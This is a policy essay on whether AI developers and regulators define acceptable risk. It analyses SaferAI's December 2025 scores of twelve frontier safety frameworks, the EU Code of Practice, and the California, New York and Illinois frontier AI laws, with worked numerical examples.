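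In 2025, xAI said that it used public benchmarks to measure safety "transparently". It also argued that AI is harder to manage than aerospace engineering because nobody can anticipate everything people will do with a general-purpose model. This is fair, but it weakens the case for judging a model by its answers to a fixed list of questions, because such a list measures less of the risk when the company can foresee less about how people will use the model.

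## Twelve frameworks scored on risk tolerance

In December 2025, SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the cyberattack estimates discussed earlier, published scores for the frameworks of twelve AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, describes the scoring, which included a group of criteria on whether each company had defined a risk tolerance. The highest score on that group was 22%.

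The twelve frameworks came from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, which all published them after the Seoul summit. Six other companies had promised frameworks but had not published them. The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, which produced 780 scores. For each score, they published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement. A score of 0% means the company did not mention a practice, 50% means it addressed the practice moderately well, and 100% means it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

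The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

### The benchmark

The benchmark comes from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper defines a risk tolerance as the total risk from AI that society will accept, and says regulators should set it through a democratic process. Until they do, it says developers should set and document their own tolerances after consulting the public. The scoring criteria are closer to NIST's definition because, under them, a risk tolerance is the most risk that the company itself will accept.

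Under the benchmark, a developer first sets a tolerance, preferably as a maximum yearly probability of a stated amount of harm. Where the harm is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues accept, at least for now, a described scenario with a numerical probability. Their example is a 10% yearly limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit is lax, since it would allow about one such event per decade.

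The developer then chooses a key risk indicator, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, as a measurable proxy for the danger. It also chooses a key control indicator, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses, as a proxy for how well safeguards work. The developer sets thresholds for these indicators in pairs, so that a model with a certain hacking score must have safeguards that reach a certain level. If the safeguards fall short, the developer pauses until they improve. A capability threshold is a threshold on a risk indicator, and Campos and colleagues state that it is distinct from the risk tolerance.

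Finally, the developer has to use a risk model to show that each pair keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance. Campos and colleagues point out that any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the required safeguards determine the third. Suppose a model with a certain hacking score would, without safeguards, add a 20% chance per year of a serious attack on a power grid. If the developer tolerates 1%, its safeguards must remove 95% of the added risk. If the best available safeguards remove only 80%, the developer has to limit itself to a weaker model that would add at most 5% without safeguards. If it releases the stronger model anyway, it has accepted a 4% chance per year, whether or not it has calculated that figure.

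Campos and colleagues argue that most outsiders cannot tell what such an implicit tolerance is, because they would need the developer's risk model and estimate of how well its safeguards work.

Developers can set the risk tolerance, build the risk model and choose both sets of thresholds before they train a model, because only the testing requires the finished model. This fits the order that Map 1.5 of the AI RMF suggests.

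### What the companies scored

Three criteria on the content of a tolerance make up 80% of the tolerance score: whether the company describes the most harm it will accept, whether it gives a numerical probability for that harm, and whether it states both probability and severity in numbers. Two criteria on how the company chose its tolerance make up the remaining 20%.

| Company | Describes a tolerance in words | Gives a numerical probability | Tolerance score | Shows that safeguards keep risk below the tolerance | Overall score |
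|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 22% | 25% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 16% | 25% | 33% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 13% | 10% | 16% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 7% | 10% | 34% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 7% | 25% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 7% | 25% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 4% | 50% | 20% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 3% | 25% | 16% |
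| Naver | 10% | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 8% |

Companies earned nearly all their credit by describing harms. Meta came first because it listed catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each risk area it covered. Google DeepMind did poorly because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it and had no criteria at the time for accepting the risk of misalignment.

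All twelve frameworks scored zero on the criterion for stating both probability and severity in numbers. Three received 10% on the easier criterion about probability, although none of the three gave a probability. Meta received its 10% for saying it hoped its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

No company documented a process for choosing a tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10% for seeking outside guidance because it mentioned drawing on research and information from industry forums, and the other eleven companies scored 0%. None explained why its tolerance differed from the norms in other industries, which is hard to explain without stating a tolerance.

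Companies could have scored much higher without precise estimates of harm. Under the published weights, a company that fully described its scenarios and gave each one a numerical probability would have scored 53%, even without consulting anyone or quantifying severity.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that matches the highest-scoring company on each criterion. For governance the ceiling was 75%, so a company could improve greatly by copying others. For risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes tolerance, the ceiling was 39%, compared with a median score of 17%. For tolerance alone, the ceiling was 23%.

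The researchers suggest that companies have neglected governance practices that already exist, while good methods for analyzing AI risk may not exist yet. A lack of methods explains poor risk estimates better than it explains the failure to set a limit. A company can decide without new science that it will not accept more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and public consultation is an old practice. But a company that cannot estimate its risk well may not want to publish a limit it cannot show it is meeting. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may also expose companies to legal liability.

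### From thresholds to remaining risk

The other criteria in the same area measure whether a company has turned its tolerance into thresholds and safeguards. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on numerical capability thresholds. None scored above 10% on numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model succeed. Without such figures, a developer has little to put into a risk model.

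Ten companies also scored 10% or lower on tracking changes outside the model that affect risk, such as attackers becoming more skilled. A company that monitors only its models would miss a rise in attacks like the one in the earlier worked example.

Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for showing that its thresholds and safeguards keep risk low enough. It had explained why models with certain abilities needed stronger protection against theft. That reasoning is useful, but 50% seems generous for a criterion about staying below a risk tolerance, since Google DeepMind scored only 10% for describing one. The researchers also write elsewhere in the study that no company attempted this justification.

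### How OpenAI's score adds up

OpenAI had the highest score for risk analysis and evaluation, at 28%, and received 50% for describing a risk tolerance in words. The researchers inferred that OpenAI implicitly considers the disasters it associates with its Critical thresholds unacceptable, such as a new biological threat that could kill millions. They also gave some credit for its definition of severe harm, which includes approximate figures. OpenAI did not receive full credit because it had not stated the most risk it would accept or connected its thresholds to that definition.

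OpenAI received 10% on numerical probability because its definition of severe harm reflected some awareness of measurement. It received 0% on stating probability and severity together. The average of 50%, 10% and 0% is 20%. OpenAI also scored zero on both process criteria, so its tolerance score is 80% of 20%, or 16%.

The 50% score now looks high, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, a model it rated Critical. The Critical thresholds therefore describe the disasters OpenAI fears, but not how likely one must be for OpenAI to withhold a model.

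OpenAI scored better, at 34%, on turning risk into thresholds and safeguards. It scored 75% for describing three ways that safeguards could prevent misuse: the model resists attempts to get dangerous help, monitoring catches people who get through, or only trusted users have access. It scored 10% on the equivalent criterion for protection against theft because it listed security measures without specifying what level of protection would be enough.

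OpenAI's framework received 25% for linking its thresholds and safeguards to a tolerance. OpenAI's staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, which the researchers treated as an early form of the required pairing. They deducted points because OpenAI did not specify how its Safety Advisory Group should judge the reports, and because its clause on rivals lets the accepted risk depend on what other companies do.

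OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical capability threshold scored 50%. The researchers objected that OpenAI could resume once it had specified adequate safeguards, without demonstrating that they worked. OpenAI's handling of Astra later exposed this weakness.

### How far to trust the scores

The study measures what companies have written, so a low score does not show that a company lacks a tolerance. A company with a strict but unpublished limit could score zero and still satisfy Map 1.5. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should disclose such commitments because outsiders cannot otherwise hold them to account. Scores can also be too high, since a company may not do what it has written. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that its framework had led readers to expect.

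The researchers also checked whether a commitment existed, not whether it was good. A company could set a limit as lax as a 10% yearly chance of damage to critical infrastructure and still get full marks for the form of its tolerance. It would lose points only if it didn't justify departing from the limits of stricter industries.

SaferAI's role is a more serious concern. Three of the study's six authors, Campos, Papadatos and Murray, also helped write the benchmark. A company that shares the Frontier Model Forum's view that numerical risk estimates are unreliable will score badly on a benchmark that requires them. SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which came third overall. The researchers disclose this, and it does not seem to have affected the results on risk tolerance, where G42 received only 7%.

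Some scores depend on judgment. OpenAI received 10% on numerical probability for its definition of severe harm, while xAI received 0%, although its definition of a catastrophe was more exact at the time. Giving xAI the same 10% would have raised its tolerance score from 13% to 16%, level with OpenAI's. The tolerance criteria make up just under 9% of the overall score, so Anthropic could lead the overall ranking with 7% on tolerance.

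These problems are a reason not to rely on small differences between companies, but they do not undermine the main finding, which readers can check by searching the twelve documents for a maximum probability of harm. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, describes the same gap, a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk and linking capabilities to it. Murray also contributed to that update, so it is not fully independent support.

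A reply from a company could help settle whether it has an unpublished tolerance, but the study's main text reports no replies, and none of the twelve companies appears to have published a reply.

### What has changed since the scoring

OpenAI is the only one of the five companies discussed in earlier sections that still uses the framework version SaferAI scored. The 2026 revisions would probably change several results.

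- Anthropic received 50% for its promise to pause, which it has since dropped in most situations. Its comparison of novel weapons with COVID-19 could raise its 25% for describing a tolerance.
- Meta also received 50% for its policy on halting, which depended on the word "Stop" at its highest threshold. That score would probably fall now that Meta may continue with safeguards.
- xAI has removed the death toll and dollar figure that earned it 50% for describing a tolerance. If that score fell to 10%, its tolerance score would drop from 13% to about 3%.
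- Google DeepMind now has criteria for accepting the risk of misalignment, so one reason for its 10% no longer applies.

The zeros for stating probability and severity in numbers would remain, because none of the five publishes a maximum probability of harm.

The researchers had already recorded weaker wording in Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision, which they scored. An earlier version gave AI progress at twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerous acceleration. The revision refers instead to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". If the company had published a limit on harm and left it unchanged, it could explain the new wording by saying it had learned more about the danger. Without a published tolerance, readers cannot tell whether the company has changed its estimate of the danger or decided to accept more risk.

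Nobody appears to have rescored the 2026 frameworks on SaferAI's criteria. The closest alternative is a series of report cards from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the same month as SaferAI's scores, expert reviewers concluded that companies still lacked measurable thresholds and clearly defined triggers for safeguards. This separate panel's conclusion supports SaferAI's assessment, although it does not address tolerances directly.

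The next edition, from July 2026, graded nine companies, none above a C+. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 out of 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that safety frameworks are only one of six categories, which also include current harms and information sharing. A company can therefore improve its grade without saying more about acceptable risk.

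Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Both companies rewrote their frameworks between the two editions, but the overall ranking does not show how much the rewrites affected their positions. xAI's new framework took effect only on June 30, which may have been too late to influence its grade.

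## The EU Code of Practice and US state laws

If developers don't state how much risk is acceptable, a public authority could do it for them. Since 2025, the European Union and three US states have adopted rules for developers of the most capable models. A risk tolerance has to cover both the size of a harm and its likelihood. California's law defines the size of a catastrophe in numbers, but none of these rules appears to limit how likely a catastrophe may be.

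### What signatories of the EU Code must do

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are risks specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet this duty. Signing the Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not listed, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

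Under Measure 4.1 of the chapter, signatories must describe and justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, they set "systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities". They may add a model's tendencies or estimates of risk to the definition, but these can't replace capabilities. At least one tier must lie above the model's current capabilities.

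Signatories must use tiers for four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, they may use other criteria only if tiers aren't suitable. Capability thresholds are therefore compulsory for the dangers that most company frameworks cover, while a numerical limit on risk is optional. Koessler and colleagues proposed deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk, but a signatory can set its tiers without such a limit.

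The Code's glossary defines a tier as corresponding to "a certain level of systemic risk". As in the earlier worked example, a tier corresponds to a level of risk only under assumptions about factors outside the model. The Code's own list of sources of risk includes such factors, among them the number of users and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. Signatories must justify how their use of the tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable. A serious justification would need a risk model that connects the tiers to the level of risk.

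The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists Measure 4.1 under "Setting a Risk Tolerance" and summarizes it as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". The Code's wording is weaker because it requires companies to make their capability tiers measurable, but not the level of risk they accept.

Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they may do so in words. The Code's examples include a risk score of "moderate" and a matrix entry that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. When signatories compare a risk with their criteria, they must include a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment, tests that miss some of its abilities, and people getting around its safeguards. The Code does not specify the size of the margin.

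Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. They must also act if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

This rule is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument that a company may have reason to continue despite a high risk if rivals would continue anyway. As a signatory, Anthropic would have to conclude that the risk was acceptable, not just that stopping would do no good. But Anthropic writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could try to make them account for rivals' behavior.

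Some of the Code's requirements also depend on other models. A developer does not have to meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible as far as theft is concerned, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But one company can remove the security requirement for every weaker model by publishing the weights of a powerful one.

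### One model and two acceptable risks

Suppose a company plans to release a model that is good at hacking. Cyberattacks are among the four specified risks, so the company has to assess them. It develops a scenario in which criminals use the model to shut down hospitals' computer systems and demand a ransom.

The company then defines three tiers and lists the safeguards that each requires. A model in the first tier can help skilled attackers use known methods. A model in the second can break into a typical hospital network without human help, and a model in the third can do the same to a very well-defended network.

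In tests, the model breaks into the typical network in 7 of 20 attempts, so it has clearly reached the second tier. It fails in all 20 attempts on the well-defended network, but its true success rate there could still be as high as about 14%, so the company can't yet be confident that the model falls short of the third tier. After 280 more failed attempts, the upper limit drops to about 1%, and the company places the model in the second tier.

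Staff estimate that without safeguards the model would lead to four additional serious attacks on hospitals a year. They expect the planned safeguards to prevent 90% of these, leaving 0.4. As a safety margin, they assume the safeguards will prevent only 80%, which leaves 0.8.

If the company's criterion is at most one additional attack a year, the risk is acceptable and the company may release the model. If its criterion is at most one every ten years, the risk is eight times the limit, and the company has to withhold or restrict the model. It might offer the model only to vetted security teams. Staff estimate that this would reduce attackers' access by 95%, which would lower the risk to 0.04 attacks a year. After a new assessment, the company may then release the restricted version.

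Both decisions follow the Code's steps, although one leaves hospitals with twenty times as much added risk as the other. A company could also use no numbers and write that a serious attack is "unlikely" and that an unlikely attack is acceptable. The Code permits estimates like this, though the EU's regulator might not accept the justification.

### What the Commission can enforce

The European Commission enforces the AI Act through its AI Office. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with enforcement from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover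 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply to the duties in the Act, which sets no maximum probability of harm. Following the Code helps a company show that it complies with the Act but is not conclusive evidence, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had accepted too much risk.

The Commission will have better information than the public. Signatories must give the AI Office their frameworks and their reports on each model. They may redact the reports only where national security law requires it. Each report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The public gets summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

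The Commission could gradually establish a level of acceptable risk through its decisions. If it rejected a limit of one additional hospital attack a year and accepted a limit of one every ten years, other developers would know roughly what it expected, provided it published its reasons. But it would have to choose the level itself, because neither the Act nor the Code sets one.

### California's definition of a catastrophe

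California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenues above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Brookings, a policy research organization, estimates that about five to eight companies meet this definition.

SB 53 specifies the size of the harm much more exactly than the EU Code does. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

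The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Under the second, an attack on a power grid may fall outside the definition if criminals direct the model throughout, however much damage the attack does. Most of the cybercrime in the studies discussed earlier involves people using AI in this way.

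The law is clearer than many company frameworks about one baseline. Its definition excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A developer can therefore use this exclusion if its model's answer is also in a textbook, but not merely because a rival's model gives the same answer.

"Foreseeable and material" is the only indication of likelihood in the definition, and SB 53 does not define the phrase. The phrase determines which risks a developer has to address, not which ones it may accept. SB 53 does not prohibit releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer estimates that its model has a 2% chance per year of causing an incident that kills more than 50 people. If the developer's own framework allows that risk and the developer makes the required disclosures,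 SB 53 alone would not prohibit the release.

A developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Capability thresholds were a voluntary practice before the law required developers to document them, and each developer still chooses where to set its own.

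The law does make those choices more binding. A large developer must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The law does not seem to require publication before the change takes effect, so a developer could raise a threshold, release a model and explain the change several weeks later.

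### The reference to national standards

SB 53 might also bring in a risk tolerance by requiring a developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The AI RMF, a voluntary framework from the federal standards agency, is an obvious candidate, though the law does not name it.

California requires developers to comply with their published frameworks. If a developer's framework said that it follows Map 1.5 and Measure 2.6 of the AI RMF, California could enforce that commitment, even though NIST's guidance is voluntary. The developer would then have to document a risk tolerance and show that residual risk does not exceed it.

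A developer can avoid this by making a weaker promise. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that its approach is "informed by" standards including the AI RMF. This wording does not commit OpenAI to any particular subcategory. SB 53 requires only that a company describe how it approaches such standards.

Even a full commitment to the AI RMF would not give a developer a level of acceptable risk. NIST tells organizations to look first to existing regulations and guidelines for their risk tolerance, but California tells developers to look to national standards. A developer that follows both references is led back to the AI RMF and has to choose the level itself.

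SB 53 also has a procedure for updating its definitions, but that procedure does not cover this gap. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The procedure does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required developers to write a safety protocol aimed at "critical harm". The amended act instead requires them to publish a framework describing how they handle thresholds for "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services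 may adopt rules to implement the act. The office might use this power to ask for more detailed thresholds, but it is unclear whether it could set a maximum level of risk.

Illinois then enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main addition is that large developers must commission an independent audit every year from January 2028. A first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and a later one as much as $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

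The law firm Akerman says the auditors will determine whether developers follow their own protocols. These audits are more useful when the protocol is exact. If a company has promised to release a model only when the added chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000 per year, an auditor can ask for the estimate, check how staff made it, and compare it with the limit. If the promise requires only that the risk be "acceptable", the auditor can confirm that someone signed a document saying it was, but has no limit to compare the risk with.

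| Rules | Size of the harm | Tolerated likelihood | Who decides that a risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Described in words, such as "large-scale" cyberattacks | None; signatories must set their own acceptance criteria | The developer, subject to the Commission's powers under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | None; "foreseeable and material" determines which risks count | The developer |
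| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Apparently none | The developer, under any rules the state office adopts |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | Apparently none | The developer; auditors check whether it follows its own framework |

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance documents

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how the company meets California's law and the EU Code. It is the framework that California's law requires and a public summary of a document that OpenAI gives to the EU's AI Office.

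OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. These figures are far below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in its Preparedness Framework. The definition mentions deaths but not serious injuries, which California also counts. However, OpenAI presents the 50-death and $1 billion figures as examples, not the whole definition.

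The capability thresholds hardly change, however. OpenAI sorts abilities into three tiers, and for biology and cybersecurity the second and third closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. A model that can't help anyone kill thousands of people might still help someone kill 60, so if OpenAI had derived those thresholds from a level of risk, lowering the harm this much would probably have moved them. The match suggests that OpenAI did not calculate either set of thresholds from the harm it names.

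OpenAI's public summary has no such tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks for which the Code requires them. OpenAI describes its work on this risk as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may be more useful than testing beforehand. That may be right, since an influence campaign depends on how people use a model over time, but Measure 4.1 does not appear to allow an exception. The version OpenAI gives to the AI Office may include the tiers.

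OpenAI's new document is more explicit than its Preparedness Framework about how the company accepts a risk. OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It then considers the residual risk with a safety margin, and documents why the risk is acceptable and when that judgment might cease to hold. If the residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", it does not deploy the model without further safeguards. Comparing residual risk with an acceptable level closely resembles the comparison in NIST's Measure 2.6. But OpenAI does not say what the acceptable levels are, so the limit is no clearer than in the Preparedness Framework.

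Anthropic also keeps its legal duties separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and has its own definitions. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations. That framework describes tiers of capability and safeguards, but it does not give a maximum probability of catastrophe either.

This separation lets a company revise its voluntary policy as it learns more about the dangers, and include goals that go beyond the law, without having to fit every threshold to a statutory definition. But it may also limit what the law enforces. California requires a developer to comply with its own "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. The promise to halt development at Critical capability appears only in the Preparedness Framework, so breaking it might not violate the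 duty to comply. The state could still act if the company made misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### Should the law set the level?

The best reason to leave the level to developers is that lawmakers would have to choose a number on very weak evidence. Estimates of the harm from a model can differ by a factor of ten, and a limit written into a statute is hard to change. Developers can revise their limits as tests and risk models improve, and they know more about their models than regulators do. In a statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the EU chapter call for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and warn that nobody in the office is assigned to follow frontier developments. A regulator in that position could easily set a limit too high or too low.

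A limit that a company chooses for itself can still constrain it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, acknowledges that signatories of the EU Code decide how much risk is acceptable, but points out that setting the criteria in advance keeps them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This is a real benefit, but a signatory must confirm its framework only two weeks before it puts a model on the market, when it probably has most of its test results. It can also update the framework later if it explains the change.

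One argument against leaving the level to developers is that these laws hold companies to what they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less. A company that publishes an exact limit and then exceeds it may face a penalty in California or a critical audit in Illinois, whereas it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable". Some companies may still be exact to win the trust of customers or regulators, but none of the frameworks discussed here states a maximum probability.

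Disclosure is also a poor protection for the people most at risk. Akerman compares the Illinois law loosely with securities regulation, under which companies disclose their risks and buyers judge for themselves. Investors can avoid a disclosed risk by not buying the shares, but people can't avoid an epidemic by refusing to use the model that helped cause it.

The lack of evidence is also a weaker objection than it seems. California's lawmakers chose 50 people and $1 billion without a scientific method for deriving those figures, because deciding which harms are serious enough to regulate is a political judgment. So is deciding how likely such a harm is allowed to be. Checking whether a company has stayed within a probability limit is a harder problem, because people can count the deaths after an incident but cannot observe whether its probability was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

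That difficulty is a good reason not to punish a company just because its estimate was wrong, but a weaker reason to let it keep its limit vague. A law could let each developer choose its own limit but require it to publish that limit as a number, such as a maximum yearly probability of the incident that SB 53 already defines. Regulators could then compare developers' limits and ask why one accepted a hundred times as much risk as another.
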